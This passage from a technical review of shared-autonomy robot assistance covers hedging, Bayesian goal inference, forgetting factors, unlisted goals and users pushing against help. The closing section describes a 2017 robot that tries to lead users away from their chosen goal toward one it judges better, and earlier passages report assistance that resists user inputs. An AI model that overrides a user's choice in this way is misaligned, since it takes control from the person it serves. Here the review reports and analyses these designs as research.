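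Hedging was nevertheless significantly slower in total than either alternative. People usually finished before the robot, so the robot's speed set the total time, and the hedging robot moved slowly because it kept replanning. The other two robots had a fixed destination once they chose a box, so they could use a more optimised motion planner. Some of the extra five to seven seconds may come from the software of the time rather than from hedging itself. The safety result is also limited, because the study did not include a predict-then-act robot that kept observing the person and could revise its prediction, which might have avoided some of the collisions.

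Participants' ratings of the robot did not depend on the method once the researchers accounted for collisions. Participants gave lower ratings after trials with a collision, which suggests that they cared more about the robot avoiding them than about how it chose its boxes.

### Moving before the person has chosen

The early help that saved effort in the feeding study can also be unwelcome. Unlike a predict-then-act arm, a hedging arm can start moving before the person has touched the joystick. In Javdani and colleagues' ten-person grasping study, people were faster with hedging than with blending but felt less in control. Grasping required little rotation before the reach, so early help saved them less tedious work than it did in the feeding study.

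Hedged motion can also be hard to interpret, because it may not be the motion that anyone would make toward any one goal. Liu and colleagues measure how clearly a movement a indicates an inferred goal g* by

L(a) = log p(a | g*) − log max p(a | g), with the maximum taken over the other goals

The probabilities come from the model of how a person would steer toward each goal. For the forward step from (0, 0), they are equal for the two cups and L is zero. Someone watching the arm cannot tell whether the assistant has inferred the left cup, the right cup or neither. In this case, the assistant doesn't know the goal either. But the person may keep steering when they could let go, or fail to notice that the assistant has started to favor the wrong cup. Liu and colleagues' system avoids this ambiguity by assisting only toward the most likely goal, so it loses the shared help that hedging offers.

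In a shared workspace, an action that is good on average can be bad for the goal the person actually has. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot that had to avoid the object its partner was reaching for. Two objects lay behind the robot and one in front. Going for the object in front was the best action on average across the person's possible goals, and the robot did so just as the person reached for that object.

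### Failures found by automatic search

Bhatt and colleagues found that case with software that searches for scenarios in which an assistant does badly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) had introduced this kind of search for shared autonomy in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They simulated both the arm and its user, and varied the positions of two bottles and the wobble in the user's path. A trial ended when the arm reached the right bottle or after 10 seconds.

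The search sorts trials into a grid by the distance between the bottles and how far the user strays from a straight path. For each cell, the software keeps the slowest trial found so far, and it makes small changes to the kept trials to find new ones. Coverage is the share of cells that contain any trial, whether or not the assistant succeeded. After 10,000 trials, the search had covered 63 percent of the grid, compared with 48 percent for random sampling. These figures measure how widely each method explored, not how often the assistant failed. The time in each cell is the slowest the search found under those conditions, so it is not typical.

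Many of the failures were unsurprising, because the bottles stood close together or the user wobbled so much that the assistant inferred the wrong bottle. But the arm also failed with an almost perfect user when one bottle stood just behind the other and the user wanted the far one. It reached the near bottle on the way and stopped there.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two features of the software. Its cost function was flat far from a bottle and fell as the hand came close, which was meant to help with the final alignment. As the arm neared the first bottle, the lower cost there led the assistant to infer that the user wanted that bottle. The simulated user also pushed more gently when close to the next point on their path, and the assistant's pull toward the near bottle cancelled those pushes. When the researchers removed the sloping part of the cost function, the arm reached the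 right bottle. A full push on the joystick would also have freed the arm, so a real user could have reached the right bottle by pushing harder against the assistant's pull. The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick.

The hedging rule averages over the goals in proportion to the assistant's belief in each, so when nearly all the belief is on the wrong bottle, the assistant moves toward that bottle and has in effect committed to it. Hedging protects people when the assistant is unsure and its probabilities reflect that, but it offers little protection when the assistant is confidently wrong. This failure was an inference error, because knowing the goal would have prevented it.

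A second test put an obstacle between the arm and a single bottle, and compared hindsight optimization with blending at α = 0.6. The grid had separate cells for trials with and without a collision. Coverage was 69 percent for blending and 47 percent for hindsight optimization. Blending's higher coverage reflects worse performance, because the search filled many of its collision cells and almost none of hindsight optimization's. Blending caused collisions even when the user steered nearly perfectly. If the user went around one side of the obstacle and the robot around the other, each motion was safe, but averaging them sent the arm straight into the obstacle.

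Hindsight optimization had a different problem. When the bottle was directly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes alternated between preparing to grasp and moving away until the 15-second limit ran out. The test had only one possible goal, so these failures came from how the system handled obstacles and the user's commands, not from hedging. The test also doesn't show what happens when the routes to two goals pass on opposite sides of an obstacle. Averaging those routes could create the same danger that blending did.

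Later searches found more failures, though their frequency in ordinary use is unknown. With a faster search, Bhatt and colleagues found failures even when the goals were far apart and the user was almost perfect, conditions under which the 2020 method had found none. They called such cases rare in practice and said a study would need a very large number of people to observe them. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes a search that uses the highest probability the robot gives to a wrong goal to separate failures caused by bad inference from other failures. In one scenario, the robot inferred the person's goal correctly, but the layout of the objects drove its arm toward its joint limits, and it had to replan.

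### Comparisons since 2025

Recent studies do not settle whether hedging is better than committing, because each also changes something else. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants in a simulation chose their favourite of several methods. The new method received 19 votes. One called HO+APF received a single vote, and participants complained that its help was "too present" and "too aggressive." The initials probably stand for hindsight optimization and an artificial potential field, which pushes the robot away from obstacles. If so, people may have disliked the hedging, the pushing or the strength of both. The new method gave little help when the robot was far from goals and obstacles, and more when it was close to either.

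*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) argues against relying on a single best guess. Its system, BRACE, uses the probabilities of all the possible goals, but only to set the robot's share of control, α. In a study in which 12 people steered a cursor, α averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3 percent of trials with BRACE, compared with 92.5 percent for the better of two earlier assistants and 72.1 percent without help. The study did not compare BRACE with a version that acted on its best guess, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using all the probabilities. It also did not test hindsight optimization.

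BRACE's low starting share seems to conflict with the feeding study, in which people benefited from strong help when uncertainty was greatest. The mathematical argument for reducing help under uncertainty assumes that more help is worth more for the person's true goal than on average across all the goals. This is true when the goals call for different movements, but turning the fork is equally useful for every bite, so the argument doesn't justify reducing help there.

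Fu and colleagues found that people preferred their system to CASPER. Both systems act on one goal at a time, so this preference is evidence for light help that people can override, not for hedging. When the robot's share is only 10 percent, a wrong guess does little harm, so averaging over the goals would add little protection. But with so small a share, the person would have to do most of the work of turning a fork.

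## Goals that change or were never on the assistant's list

Hedging helps when the assistant is unsure which of its listed goals the person wants. Suppose the list again holds two cups. The person may want the right-hand cup while the assistant favours the left-hand one. They may want a spoon, which isn't listed. Or they may start towards the left-hand cup and switch to the other halfway. In each case the person feels an unwanted pull to the left, but the assistant can reliably correct it using Bayes' rule only if they wanted the right-hand cup from the start.

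In that case, every further push to the right raises the probability of the right cup until it overtakes the left. The spoon's probability can never rise, because the two cups start with all the probability between them, and multiplying the spoon's zero by any amount of evidence leaves zero. When the person changes cups, the true goal is on the list, but the rule combines the pushes made for both cups as if they all concerned a single goal. Javdani and colleagues stated this assumption in 2017, describing a goal "which does not change during execution."

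### How past commands hold the belief in place

In their 2024 control-theoretic analysis, Aronson and Short worked out what happens when a person breaks that assumption. They took the logarithm of the belief, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For two goals, A and B, let L be the logarithm of the odds in favour of A. Then

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where vₜ = log [p(uₜ | A) / p(uₜ | B)]

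The dividing total is the same for both goals, so it cancels. L is the sum of the evidence from every command so far, with the oldest counting as much as the newest. Engineers call this a pure integrator, and its output grows without limit under a constant input.

Suppose each command toward A is twice as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. If the assistant starts at even odds, twenty such commands bring the odds for A to 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If the person then switches to B, and each new command favours B just as strongly, the assistant needs twenty commands to return to even odds and a twenty-first to favour B. The probability of A had already passed 0.999 after the first ten commands, so the next ten could hardly have improved the help, but they doubled the number of commands needed to return to even odds.

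Twenty later commands cancel twenty earlier ones only if they are equally informative, which depends on where the arm is. In the layout from the hedging example, the hand starts at (0, 0) and the cups are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2). If each push is scored by the cosine of its angle to each cup, a push from the start straight at the left cup scores 1 for that cup and 0.6 for the right one, a difference of 0.4. Midway between the cups, a push straight at the right cup scores 1 for it and −1 for the left, a difference of 2, so four pushes there cancel twenty from the start. Changing course takes the most commands while the goals still lie in similar directions, which is also when heading for the wrong one does the least harm.

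The sum can grow even faster if the software infers the goal from the arm's path, because assistance toward A moves the arm toward A, and the software then counts that movement as further evidence for A. Javdani and colleagues avoided this feedback by updating the belief from the user's commands alone.

### Letting old evidence fade

Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old sum by a forgetting factor k, between 0 and 1, before adding the new evidence:

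Lₜ = k × Lₜ₋₁ + vₜ

With k = 1 this is the standard update, and with k = 0 only the latest command counts. If k is 0.8 and every command favours A by 2 to 1, L stops growing when L = 0.8L + log 2, which gives L = 5 log 2, or odds of 32 to 1. The person can then reverse the belief with four opposing commands:

| Commands toward B | Odds without forgetting, after 20 commands toward A | Odds with k = 0.8, after levelling off |
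|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 for A | 32 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 524,288 to 1 for A | 8 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 262,144 to 1 for A | 2.6 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 131,072 to 1 for A | 1.1 to 1 for A |
| 4 | 65,536 to 1 for A | 1.9 to 1 for B |

Forgetting causes a problem when the person stops steering. If the software keeps updating on readings that favour neither goal, five such readings lower the odds from 32:1 to about 3:1, a probability of 0.76. An assistant that helps only when the probability is at least 0.8 would then stop helping someone who had let go of the stick because the arm was going the right way. *SARI* (2022), which describes an assistant that learns a user's tasks from repeated use, predicts that people will let go for this reason once they trust the robot to recognise the task. A designer could suspend the forgetting while the stick is at rest, but then it would not help a person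 who lets go because they have changed their mind.

Aronson and Short derive the forgetting factor from their analysis and leave testing it to future user studies. They also mention another possible remedy, a term that responds to changes between consecutive commands.

Another way to limit the belief is to model goal switching, as Jain and Argall did in 2018 with a 10 percent chance of a new goal at every step. With two goals and commands that each favor one goal 2 to 1, this holds the odds to about 9 to 1, and two opposing commands reverse them. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form of update with a 1 percent chance. In the two-goal example, the odds would then level off near 99 to 1 and take six opposing commands to reverse. But the software updates 30 times a second, so a 1 percent chance implies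 a change of intention every 3.3 seconds on average. At one update a second, it would imply a change every 100 seconds.

In one study, a robot pushed parts together after a person had lined them up. When a push failed, the person could reach for the robot's arm and guide it by hand. Sometimes the person was reaching for something else, but the robot mistook this for a request to be guided and moved toward them. One version of the system kept checking after inferring a request, and withdrew if the hand seemed to be heading for a work area for more than a second.

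Ten people used the system with and without this check. In trials with at least one misreading, they exerted an average force of 1.0 newton with the check and 1.7 without it, and used 9 joules of energy instead of 20. They also rated how well the robot recognized when they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with the check, compared with 3.7 without it. Trials were about 24 seconds shorter with the check, but the standard errors were around 30 seconds or more, so the time saving is uncertain. Both versions updated the belief using the same 1 percent switching chance, so the comparison supports checking a guess after acting on it but doesn't test that update method.

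### Noticing that the goal has changed

Forgetting models and switching models discount evidence because it is old, but some old evidence remains useful after a goal changes. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad can still use them in a stew. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) therefore describes a robot that looks for the moment of change. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each could belong to a known way of making some recipe. If none fits any longer, the robot infers a switch and searches for past actions consistent with the latest action, preferring those that many recipes share.

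The researchers tested this on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with simulated cooks who switched from one recipe to the other partway through. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner than one using Jain and Argall's approach, including when the cooks made mistakes on 10 percent of their steps. When the cooks kept to one recipe, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point.

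In a demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon inferred a fruit parfait, while the older one did not update until the last step. A single run with someone who knew the system is weak evidence about ordinary users. The method also needs a complete list of recipes, and it assumes that the person and robot take turns and never repeat an action. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick gives a continuous stream of small commands, few of which reveal a change of goal as clearly as putting yogurt into a glass.

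In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise a change of target from the last three seconds of a robot's motion. They trained it on simulated robots that changed targets partway, with a language model choosing each new target from the available options. When the network detects a likely switch, the software more quickly lowers the probability it assigns to the old target if recent motion no longer supports that target. On simulated test data, the network detected 97 percent of changes in where a mobile base was heading and 99 percent of changes in what an arm was reaching for, each within half a second. It also falsely detected 1.6 switches a minute for the base and 0.15 for the arm.

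The benefit was much smaller on movements by real people. The researchers replayed 100 trials in which 20 people had steered a simulated robot, some of them with instructions to change target midway. The version with the detector settled on the right region for the base 0.54 seconds earlier on average than the version without it. But the largest gain, 2.4 seconds, came in a task with no change of target. When operators had to redirect the base, the version with the detector was on average 0.04 seconds earlier in one task and 0.17 seconds later in another. For the arm, it was about 0.7 seconds earlier when operators switched from one cube to another, but no earlier when they switched from a can to a piece of fruit.

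On 20 recordings from a real arm, the average gain was 1.73 seconds but the median was only 0.14, so a few recordings account for most of the gain. Nobody received assistance in these tests, so they cannot show how people would react when help moved to another target, or how much a false switch would bother them. Contreras and colleagues warn that an overly sensitive detector could make assistance switch back and forth between two candidates when the motion is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their own system, where inferring the goal only from the direction of each command is sensitive to noise, but a smoother measure responds slowly to a new goal.

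### Where full assistance can take the arm

A faster update is no help to the person who wants the spoon, because no belief about the cups describes a spoon. Aronson and Short showed how strong this limit is for an assistant that hedges. They considered open space without obstacles, goals that are single points, and a robot that does all the moving, so that the user's commands affect only the belief. The score for taking a step a from position x toward goal g is (g − x) · a. This is highest when the step points straight at the goal and negative when it points away. Averaging over the belief gives

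Σ p(g) (g − x) · a = (m − x) · a, where m = Σ p(g) g

The point m is the average position of the goals, weighted by the belief in each. All steps have the same length, so the best step always points straight at m, and the robot stops only when it reaches m. A weighted average of points lies in the region they span, called their convex hull. For two cups, this region is the line segment between them, and for three goals it is a triangle. So whatever the user does, a robot outside the region moves toward it, and a robot inside never leaves.

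With the cups at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), a belief of 0.75 in the left cup sends the hand to (−0.5, 2). The person can never reach a spoon at (0, 3), beyond the cups. The hand may pass over a spoon at (0, 1) but cannot stop there. The person can get the spoon only if it is on the line between the cups, and only by giving commands that balance the assistant's belief at just the right value. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control. They suggest that this indirect control may explain why people are often dissatisfied with assistance that improves their performance, and how some people in their cup experiment overcame misdirected help.

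The robot's ability to stop anywhere on the line depends on the chosen score. If it minimised expected distance instead, it would go all the way to the left cup when its belief in that cup was 0.75. It would still be pulled into the region, because every step would still combine movements toward listed goals.

The assumption that the robot does all the moving matters more. Javdani and colleagues' system adds the user's full command to the assistance, so a person can push the arm out of the region. An assistant with a 10 percent share could hardly keep anyone in. The result applies to the extreme case, like the round of the bubble game in which the software did all the moving and players said it disregarded them. With less assistance, the person can reach an unlisted goal but has to work against the assistance to get there.

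### Returning control when no known goal fits

An assistant could avoid this pull by recognising that none of its goals explains what the person is doing. It cannot tell this from its belief alone, because the belief only records how the goals compare. A command with a probability of 0.4 under one goal and 0.2 under the other doubles the odds of the first goal. So does a command with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.002, although neither goal explains that command well.

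Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, kept the information that this comparison discards. Designers usually fix β, which sets how closely the model expects people to follow the best course. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate a separate β for each goal from what the user has done:

β = t × n / (2 × (λ + W))

Here t is the number of time steps so far and n is the number of dimensions in a robot command. W is the extra cost of the user's path if they wanted that goal, meaning the cost so far plus the lowest cost of finishing, minus the lowest cost of the whole trip. The constant λ keeps the estimate finite when the user steers perfectly. A high β means that the goal explains the path well. The robot's share of control is then

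α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

using the β of the most likely goal. Suppose a user has steered in three dimensions for 10 steps, so that t × n is 30, and ignore λ. If the path has an extra cost of 5 for the best-fitting goal, β is 3 and the robot takes two thirds of the control. Now suppose the extra cost is 20 for one goal and 25 for the other. With β fixed at 1, as in earlier systems, the first goal is e⁵ or about 148 times as likely, a belief of 0.993. The estimated β for that goal is only 0.75, however, so the robot takes no control.

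Zurek and colleagues saw the same pattern when they steered a simulated arm along the best path to an unlisted goal. The belief in one listed goal soon rose to 1, but the estimated β for every goal stayed low enough to leave the user in full control.

Eleven people, mostly with technical backgrounds, then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. They moved it to a listed goal, to an unlisted one, and through a pouring motion the robot had not learned. On the listed goal, the new method did about as well as ordinary blending and better than no assistance. On the other two tasks, people using the new method pressed fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path than they did with blending, which pulled the arm toward a listed goal near their route. They did about as well as they did without assistance, as expected, because the new method gives control back to the user.

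One measure in this study could have hidden the failure. Zurek and colleagues counted fast movement as inefficient, and by that measure blending looked more efficient than the other methods in the pouring task. This seems to be because blending forced people to the wrong goal, where they could not pour.

Returning control to users kept the robot from getting in their way, but they did not find it helpful. They rated every method poorly on the unlisted tasks until the robot had learned the new task from five demonstrations. After that, they pressed fewer keys in both tasks than they did without assistance, but they did not reach the unlisted goal more accurately.

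The method can mistake poor steering for a new goal. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user heading for a listed goal may look like someone doing something else. People with a tremor could therefore lose help, even though they may need it most. The method can also miss an unlisted goal. If the spoon is directly behind a cup, the path to the spoon is also a good path to the cup until the hand passes the cup. Until then, β is high and the robot helps toward the cup.

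### Proposing new goals during the task

Fu and colleagues (September 2026) also return control when no listed goal fits, but their main remedy is to keep changing the list. They describe it as a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by means of a changing set of guesses. A language model receives a description of the scene and of the goals completed or rejected so far. It makes many independent proposals for what the person might do next, and the software groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when

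1 − (goals proposed only once / all proposals) ≥ 0.95

The rule estimates the chance that another proposal would repeat a goal already found. With 40 proposals, for example, it allows at most two goals to have come up only once. It measures how thoroughly the software has sampled the language model's ideas, which may not match what people want. In practice the rule removes goals that came up only once, so an unusual goal may still be missing from the list. The initial weight of each goal depends on how often the model proposed it, so a new list also resets the assistant's belief about which goal the person has.

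The user study had three tabletop scenes, each with several objects and tasks. Twelve people used four control methods: direct teleoperation, CASPER, SAPS and the new method. SAPS blends the user's commands with those of a large pretrained robot policy. For two familiar scenes, the researchers trained SAPS on ten demonstrations of each task and gave CASPER and the new method a library of suitable skills. None of the systems had this preparation for the third, unfamiliar scene. Labels made the objects easy to identify, so recognition errors had little effect.

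In the familiar scenes, the new method succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS or CASPER. CASPER commits to a single guess and then automates the whole skill, and its wrong guesses kept interrupting users. Users complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs," and eight of the 12 ranked it last. They had told SAPS aloud what they wanted, so a missing goal cannot explain the problem. The more likely cause is how the policy carried out the request or how strongly the system mixed in its commands.

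In the unfamiliar scene, SAPS succeeded about 67 percent of the time. CASPER, which could not learn new skills, took longer than in the familiar scenes because it kept trying to infer goals it had no skills for. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* notes more generally that recognising a task does not mean the robot can carry it out. The new method also started without skills, so people had to steer through the whole task on the first run. The language model then wrote skills based on what they had done, and by the third run everyone succeeded with less steering.

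People repeated the unfamiliar tasks three times only with the new method, so some of the improvement came from practice. The 100 percent on the third attempt is therefore not comparable with the 67 percent for SAPS. The fall in steering is better evidence that the new skills helped, though practice could explain some of that too.

An assistant can also build its list of goals from camera images. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) listed the graspable regions that a camera on the arm could see, and the list included the correct one in all 20 recorded steps of tasks such as making tea. Each list took almost five seconds to build and then stayed fixed for that step. All the recordings came from one operator, who held the arm still for ten seconds beforehand and received no assistance. Such a list also leaves out any goal that doesn't begin with a grasp, such as pushing a drawer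 shut.

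## Users pushing against the assistance

When an assistant pulls toward the wrong cup, most people counteract it, meaning they give commands that oppose its contribution. But people also counteract an assistant for other reasons. A person might push right because the assistant wrongly guessed that they want the left cup. They might want the left cup but prefer to go around a glass in the way. They might be moving the stick to see how the arm responds. Or the assistant may have correctly inferred that they want the right cup but be steering them to the left one because its designers judged that cup the better choice. Telling the assistant the person's goal would fix only the first case.

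### Measuring opposition

The usual measures compare directions. If u is the user's command and a is the assistant's, each drawn as an arrow, their dot product is

u · a = |u| |a| cos θ

where |u| and |a| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. The dot product is positive when the arrows point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative once the angle passes 90 degrees. A negative value is the simplest test for counteracting. Dividing by the two lengths leaves cos θ, which ignores how hard each party pushes.

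Chen and colleagues define disagreement as one minus the average of cos θ over a trial, so it ranges from 0 when the commands always match to 2 when they are always opposite. Twelve people used a robot arm to grasp stationery from a desk, and in some trials a sound signaled them to switch items partway. Ordinary blending did not noticeably reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and it did worse than no assistance when people had to go back and forth between items. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistance people cannot interpret adds to the confusion. Blending may also have pulled the arm toward the old item, so that people spent longer pushing it back.

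An average can hide how agreement changes during a trial. A trial with perfect agreement for one half and complete opposition for the other scores 1, as does a trial in which the commands stay at right angles throughout. A single angle can also hide opposition along one direction. In the earlier layout, with the hand at (0, 0) and cups at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), if the assistant pushes straight at the left cup and the user straight at the right one, the sideways parts of their commands are exactly opposite. Yet the commands are only 53 degrees apart and their dot product is positive, because both point mostly forward.

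Belsare and colleagues use a related measure, corrective inputs, which they count as the number of times the predicted goal changes during a trial. They argue that differences in this count must come from how people steer, since the software and the scene were the same in every assisted condition. But a person can steer against the assistance for a whole trial without changing the predicted goal. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) compare the user's command with the command the arm carries out, as a possible indicator of the sense of agency.

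### Faster help that people resisted

The clearest evidence that users resist help even when it moves toward the right goal comes from a grasping study in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Ten people with experience in robotics, but not with this system, used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed it, so nobody had to switch modes. Each person grasped every object once with blending and once with hedging, and half of them used blending first. The researchers discarded trials in which the grasp failed, two with each method, and had the person repeat them.

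Both methods inferred the goal in the same way. Blending based the strength of its help on the hand's distance from the nearest object, so it gave no help at the start, while hedging moved the arm immediately. People finished significantly faster with hedging (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021).

Participants still leaned toward blending. When rating whether they would like to use each method, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hedging 4.1. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hedging), they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from 1.6 to 4.2, which just includes the neutral value of 4. However, Javdani and colleagues report in their 2017 account of the study that people felt significantly less in control with hedging (p = 0.007).

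People noticed that hedging was quicker. One said it took more practice but let them work a little faster, then added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Another said it "did things that I was not expecting." The two methods differed less on whether the robot did what the person wanted. So for some people, the arm was probably going where they wanted even though they didn't feel they were steering it.

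To see how people used the assistance, the researchers plotted each command over time, with one graph for each of the three directions and a fourth for the dot product of the user's input and the assistance. They also plotted the assistance the software would have given at each moment if it had known the true goal.

One person who preferred hedging let the arm move mostly on its own and pushed only enough to steer it to the right object. In all three of their hedged trials, this person never pushed along one horizontal direction, because the assistance was already moving the arm that way toward every object. Another person, who preferred blending, sometimes pushed against the assistance, including along that same direction. These pushes opposed both the assistance the person received and the assistance computed for the true goal. This person still finished faster with hedging than with blending.

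A wrong guess about the goal cannot explain why a user would oppose help toward the true goal. Javdani and colleagues concluded that the software's cost function did not accomplish the task in the way this user wanted. The function applied a constant penalty for every moment the hand was far from an object and a smaller one as it came close, with no term for avoiding other objects. Someone who wanted to swing wide of the canteen, or to line up the hand before moving in, would have had to push against the assistance.

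The extra line on the graph is weaker evidence than a known-goal condition, because no participant received the help it shows. If the assistant had known the goal from the start, the arm would have taken a different path and the person might have had less to oppose. The graphs also cover only two people. The researchers say that users who preferred blending often opposed the hedged help, but they give no count. It is unclear whether having to fight the hedged help made these users dislike it, or whether they fought it because they already disliked a moving arm.

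Later complaints suggest that the problem extends beyond this cost function. Participants in *Robot Trajectron V2* said that the robot sometimes approached the goal in ways they did not want. Users of SAPS said that it resisted their inputs even though they had told it their goal aloud. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) describes how an arm may have to move away from the right object briefly to get around a joint limit, which leaves the user unsure whether the assistant has inferred the right goal. A user who then pushes toward the object is working against assistance that would have reached it.

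### Overcoming help aimed at false goals

In their 2024 cup study, Aronson and Short tested the opposite case, in which the assistant could never be right because it helped only toward three false goals. These goals formed a triangle around the table, with both cups inside it. People steered the arm horizontally above the cups and pressed a button to start its descent. They could keep steering on the way down, and the gripper closed at a fixed height.

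After four trials, the researchers adjusted the difficulty based on each person's results. People who had grasped a cup at most once got an easier setting, people with two successes kept the same one, and people with three or four got a harder one.

| Trials | People | Robot's share (α) | Speed | Cups grasped | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 30 | 0.5 | Normal | 42 of 120 | 29.9 s |
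| Second set, easier | 16 | 0.2 | Half | 61 of 64 | 10.6 s |
| Second set, unchanged | 9 | 0.5 | Normal | 16 of 36 | 14.9 s |
| Second set, harder | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 times | 10 of 20 | 26.4 s |

The assistant was just as wrong in the easier setting as in the first set, yet the people who had struggled most now succeeded almost every time. When the person and the assistant command full speed in opposite directions, the arm stands still if α, the assistant's share of control, is 0.5, but moves the person's way at 60 percent of full speed if α is 0.2. The smaller share cannot explain all of the improvement, because the slower arm and the practice from the first set must have helped too.

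With α at 0.8, pushing straight back could not hold the arm still, but five people grasped a cup in half of their trials. This is better evidence of adaptation than the 42 successes in the first set, which ordinary correction could explain. Some participants described looking for a position where the arm would stay put. One placed it well enough that they "didn't need to touch the analog stick" as it came down, although it shifted a little. Aronson and Short explain that nobody designed these stable points, which arose from the combined behaviour of the assistant and the arm. Because the cups stood inside the triangle, the pulls toward the false goals could balance near the cups.

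The harder setting involved only five people, the ones who had done best in the first set. The study also had no unassisted condition, so the 35 percent success rate in the first set is hard to interpret. The false help may have caused many of the failures, or people without practice may find it hard to lower a claw onto a cup. Participants improved slightly within each set, averaging 0.3 more successes in their later trials than in their earlier ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). Many had also watched other people try before their own turn.

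In the full-assistance round of the bubble game, pushing back had no direct effect. The 24 players scored highest in that round, but any bubble earned points, so the software could raise the score by chasing one the player didn't want. The high scores show that the software moved the ball well, but not that it correctly guessed which bubble the player wanted.

After each round, the players described their strategies, and two raters sorted the answers into themes. Answers about actively controlling the ball fell from 15 under direct control to 10 with the blend and 4 with full assistance. With full assistance, 10 players described pressing keys at random, and 8 described giving hardly any input. One player began with an earlier strategy before noticing that "I was not in control," and another tried to aim but ended up mashing the keys. A third left the software alone until the ball was too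 far from any bubble, then used the keys to send it in the right direction.

Whether a user's command opposes the software's would be a poor measure of this behaviour. If someone holds down one key while the ball darts about, their command will sometimes match the software's and sometimes oppose it, and neither is meaningful.

### When a correction looks like a new goal

The standard user model does not account for the assistance, so when a user pushes only to cancel part of it, the software treats that push as evidence of where the user wants to go.

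Return to the two cups, and suppose that the person wants the left one but means to go straight ahead first, to get around a glass. The assistant has correctly inferred the left cup and commands full speed toward it, and α is 0.5. The arm moves at the average of the two commands, so to get a motion m the person has to push

u = 2m − a

The assistant's command a is (−0.45, 0.89). To move straight ahead at 89 percent of full speed, the person has to push (0.45, 0.89). That is full speed directly toward the right cup, so the push is indistinguishable from that of someone who wants the right cup.

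If the software scores pushes by the cosine of their angle to each cup, with β = 5, each reading is about 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants the right cup as from someone who wants the left. Two readings turn odds of 20 to 1 for the left cup into nearly 3 to 1 for the right. The assistant then starts to pull right while the person is already pushing that way, so they have to swing the stick left to stop the arm, and the software counts this as evidence for the left cup. The assistance can keep switching direction like this even though the person's goal never changes. If the software never discounts old evidence, a case Aronson and Short analysed as an integrator, the misleading readings also stay in the total after the person stops correcting.

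Javdani and colleagues updated the belief from the user's commands alone, but this does not prevent the loop, because the commands are themselves responses to the help.

The loop can also start when the arm has to back away from the intended cup to get around a joint limit. If the software compares each push with the motion an autonomous controller would make, a push straight at that cup has a cosine of −1 with the controller's motion away from it. If the route to the other cup is at right angles to the push, its cosine is 0, and each reading favours the other cup by 2.7 to 1 even with β as low as 1.

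Fu and colleagues partly allow for this kind of mistake, since their guard against unlisted goals is also meant to catch bad help toward the right goal. The guard would not help the person going around the glass, whose push is fully consistent with one of the listed goals. The system also saves the path a person took when correcting it and uses it to rewrite the skill. This treats the correction as information about how to do the task, but it improves only later attempts.

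It might seem that the software could simply account for its own contribution. Given the push and the help, it can work out the motion that the person was trying to produce:

m = (u + a) / 2

In the example, this gives a motion straight ahead, which favours neither cup. But m is also the arm's motion, so if a person pushes without allowing for the help, using m as evidence would let the robot's own motion raise its belief in a goal. The right correction depends on how far each person anticipates the help, which changes as they learn. In 2015 Javdani and colleagues proposed modelling the user and the robot as two players who respond to each other, but left this for future work.

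Pushes made to test the arm, like those of one participant in the cup study, cause a similar problem even when the user doesn't disagree with the assistance. Aronson and Short warn that treating such movements as goal-directed can completely derail some assistants. Ignoring the first few seconds of input would prevent some of these errors, but it would delay help for people who start toward their goal immediately.

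### Leading the user to a different goal

Most assistants assume the user has chosen the right goal. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, argued that users sometimes choose the wrong one. A person may choose a grasp that will slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. They proposed a robot that tries to lead the person to a better goal and gives way if the person won't follow.

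Their model gives each person an adaptability, written here as q, between 0 and 1. When the robot is clearly heading for a different goal, the person adopts that goal with probability q and keeps their own with probability 1 − q. The robot cannot directly observe the person's goal or q, so it maintains a probability distribution over both.

In this model, pushing back is evidence of low adaptability. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in q values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, an average of 0.5. If the robot clearly heads for the other goal and the person clearly keeps to their own, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − q. The average falls to 0.25 after one such step and about 0.17 after two.

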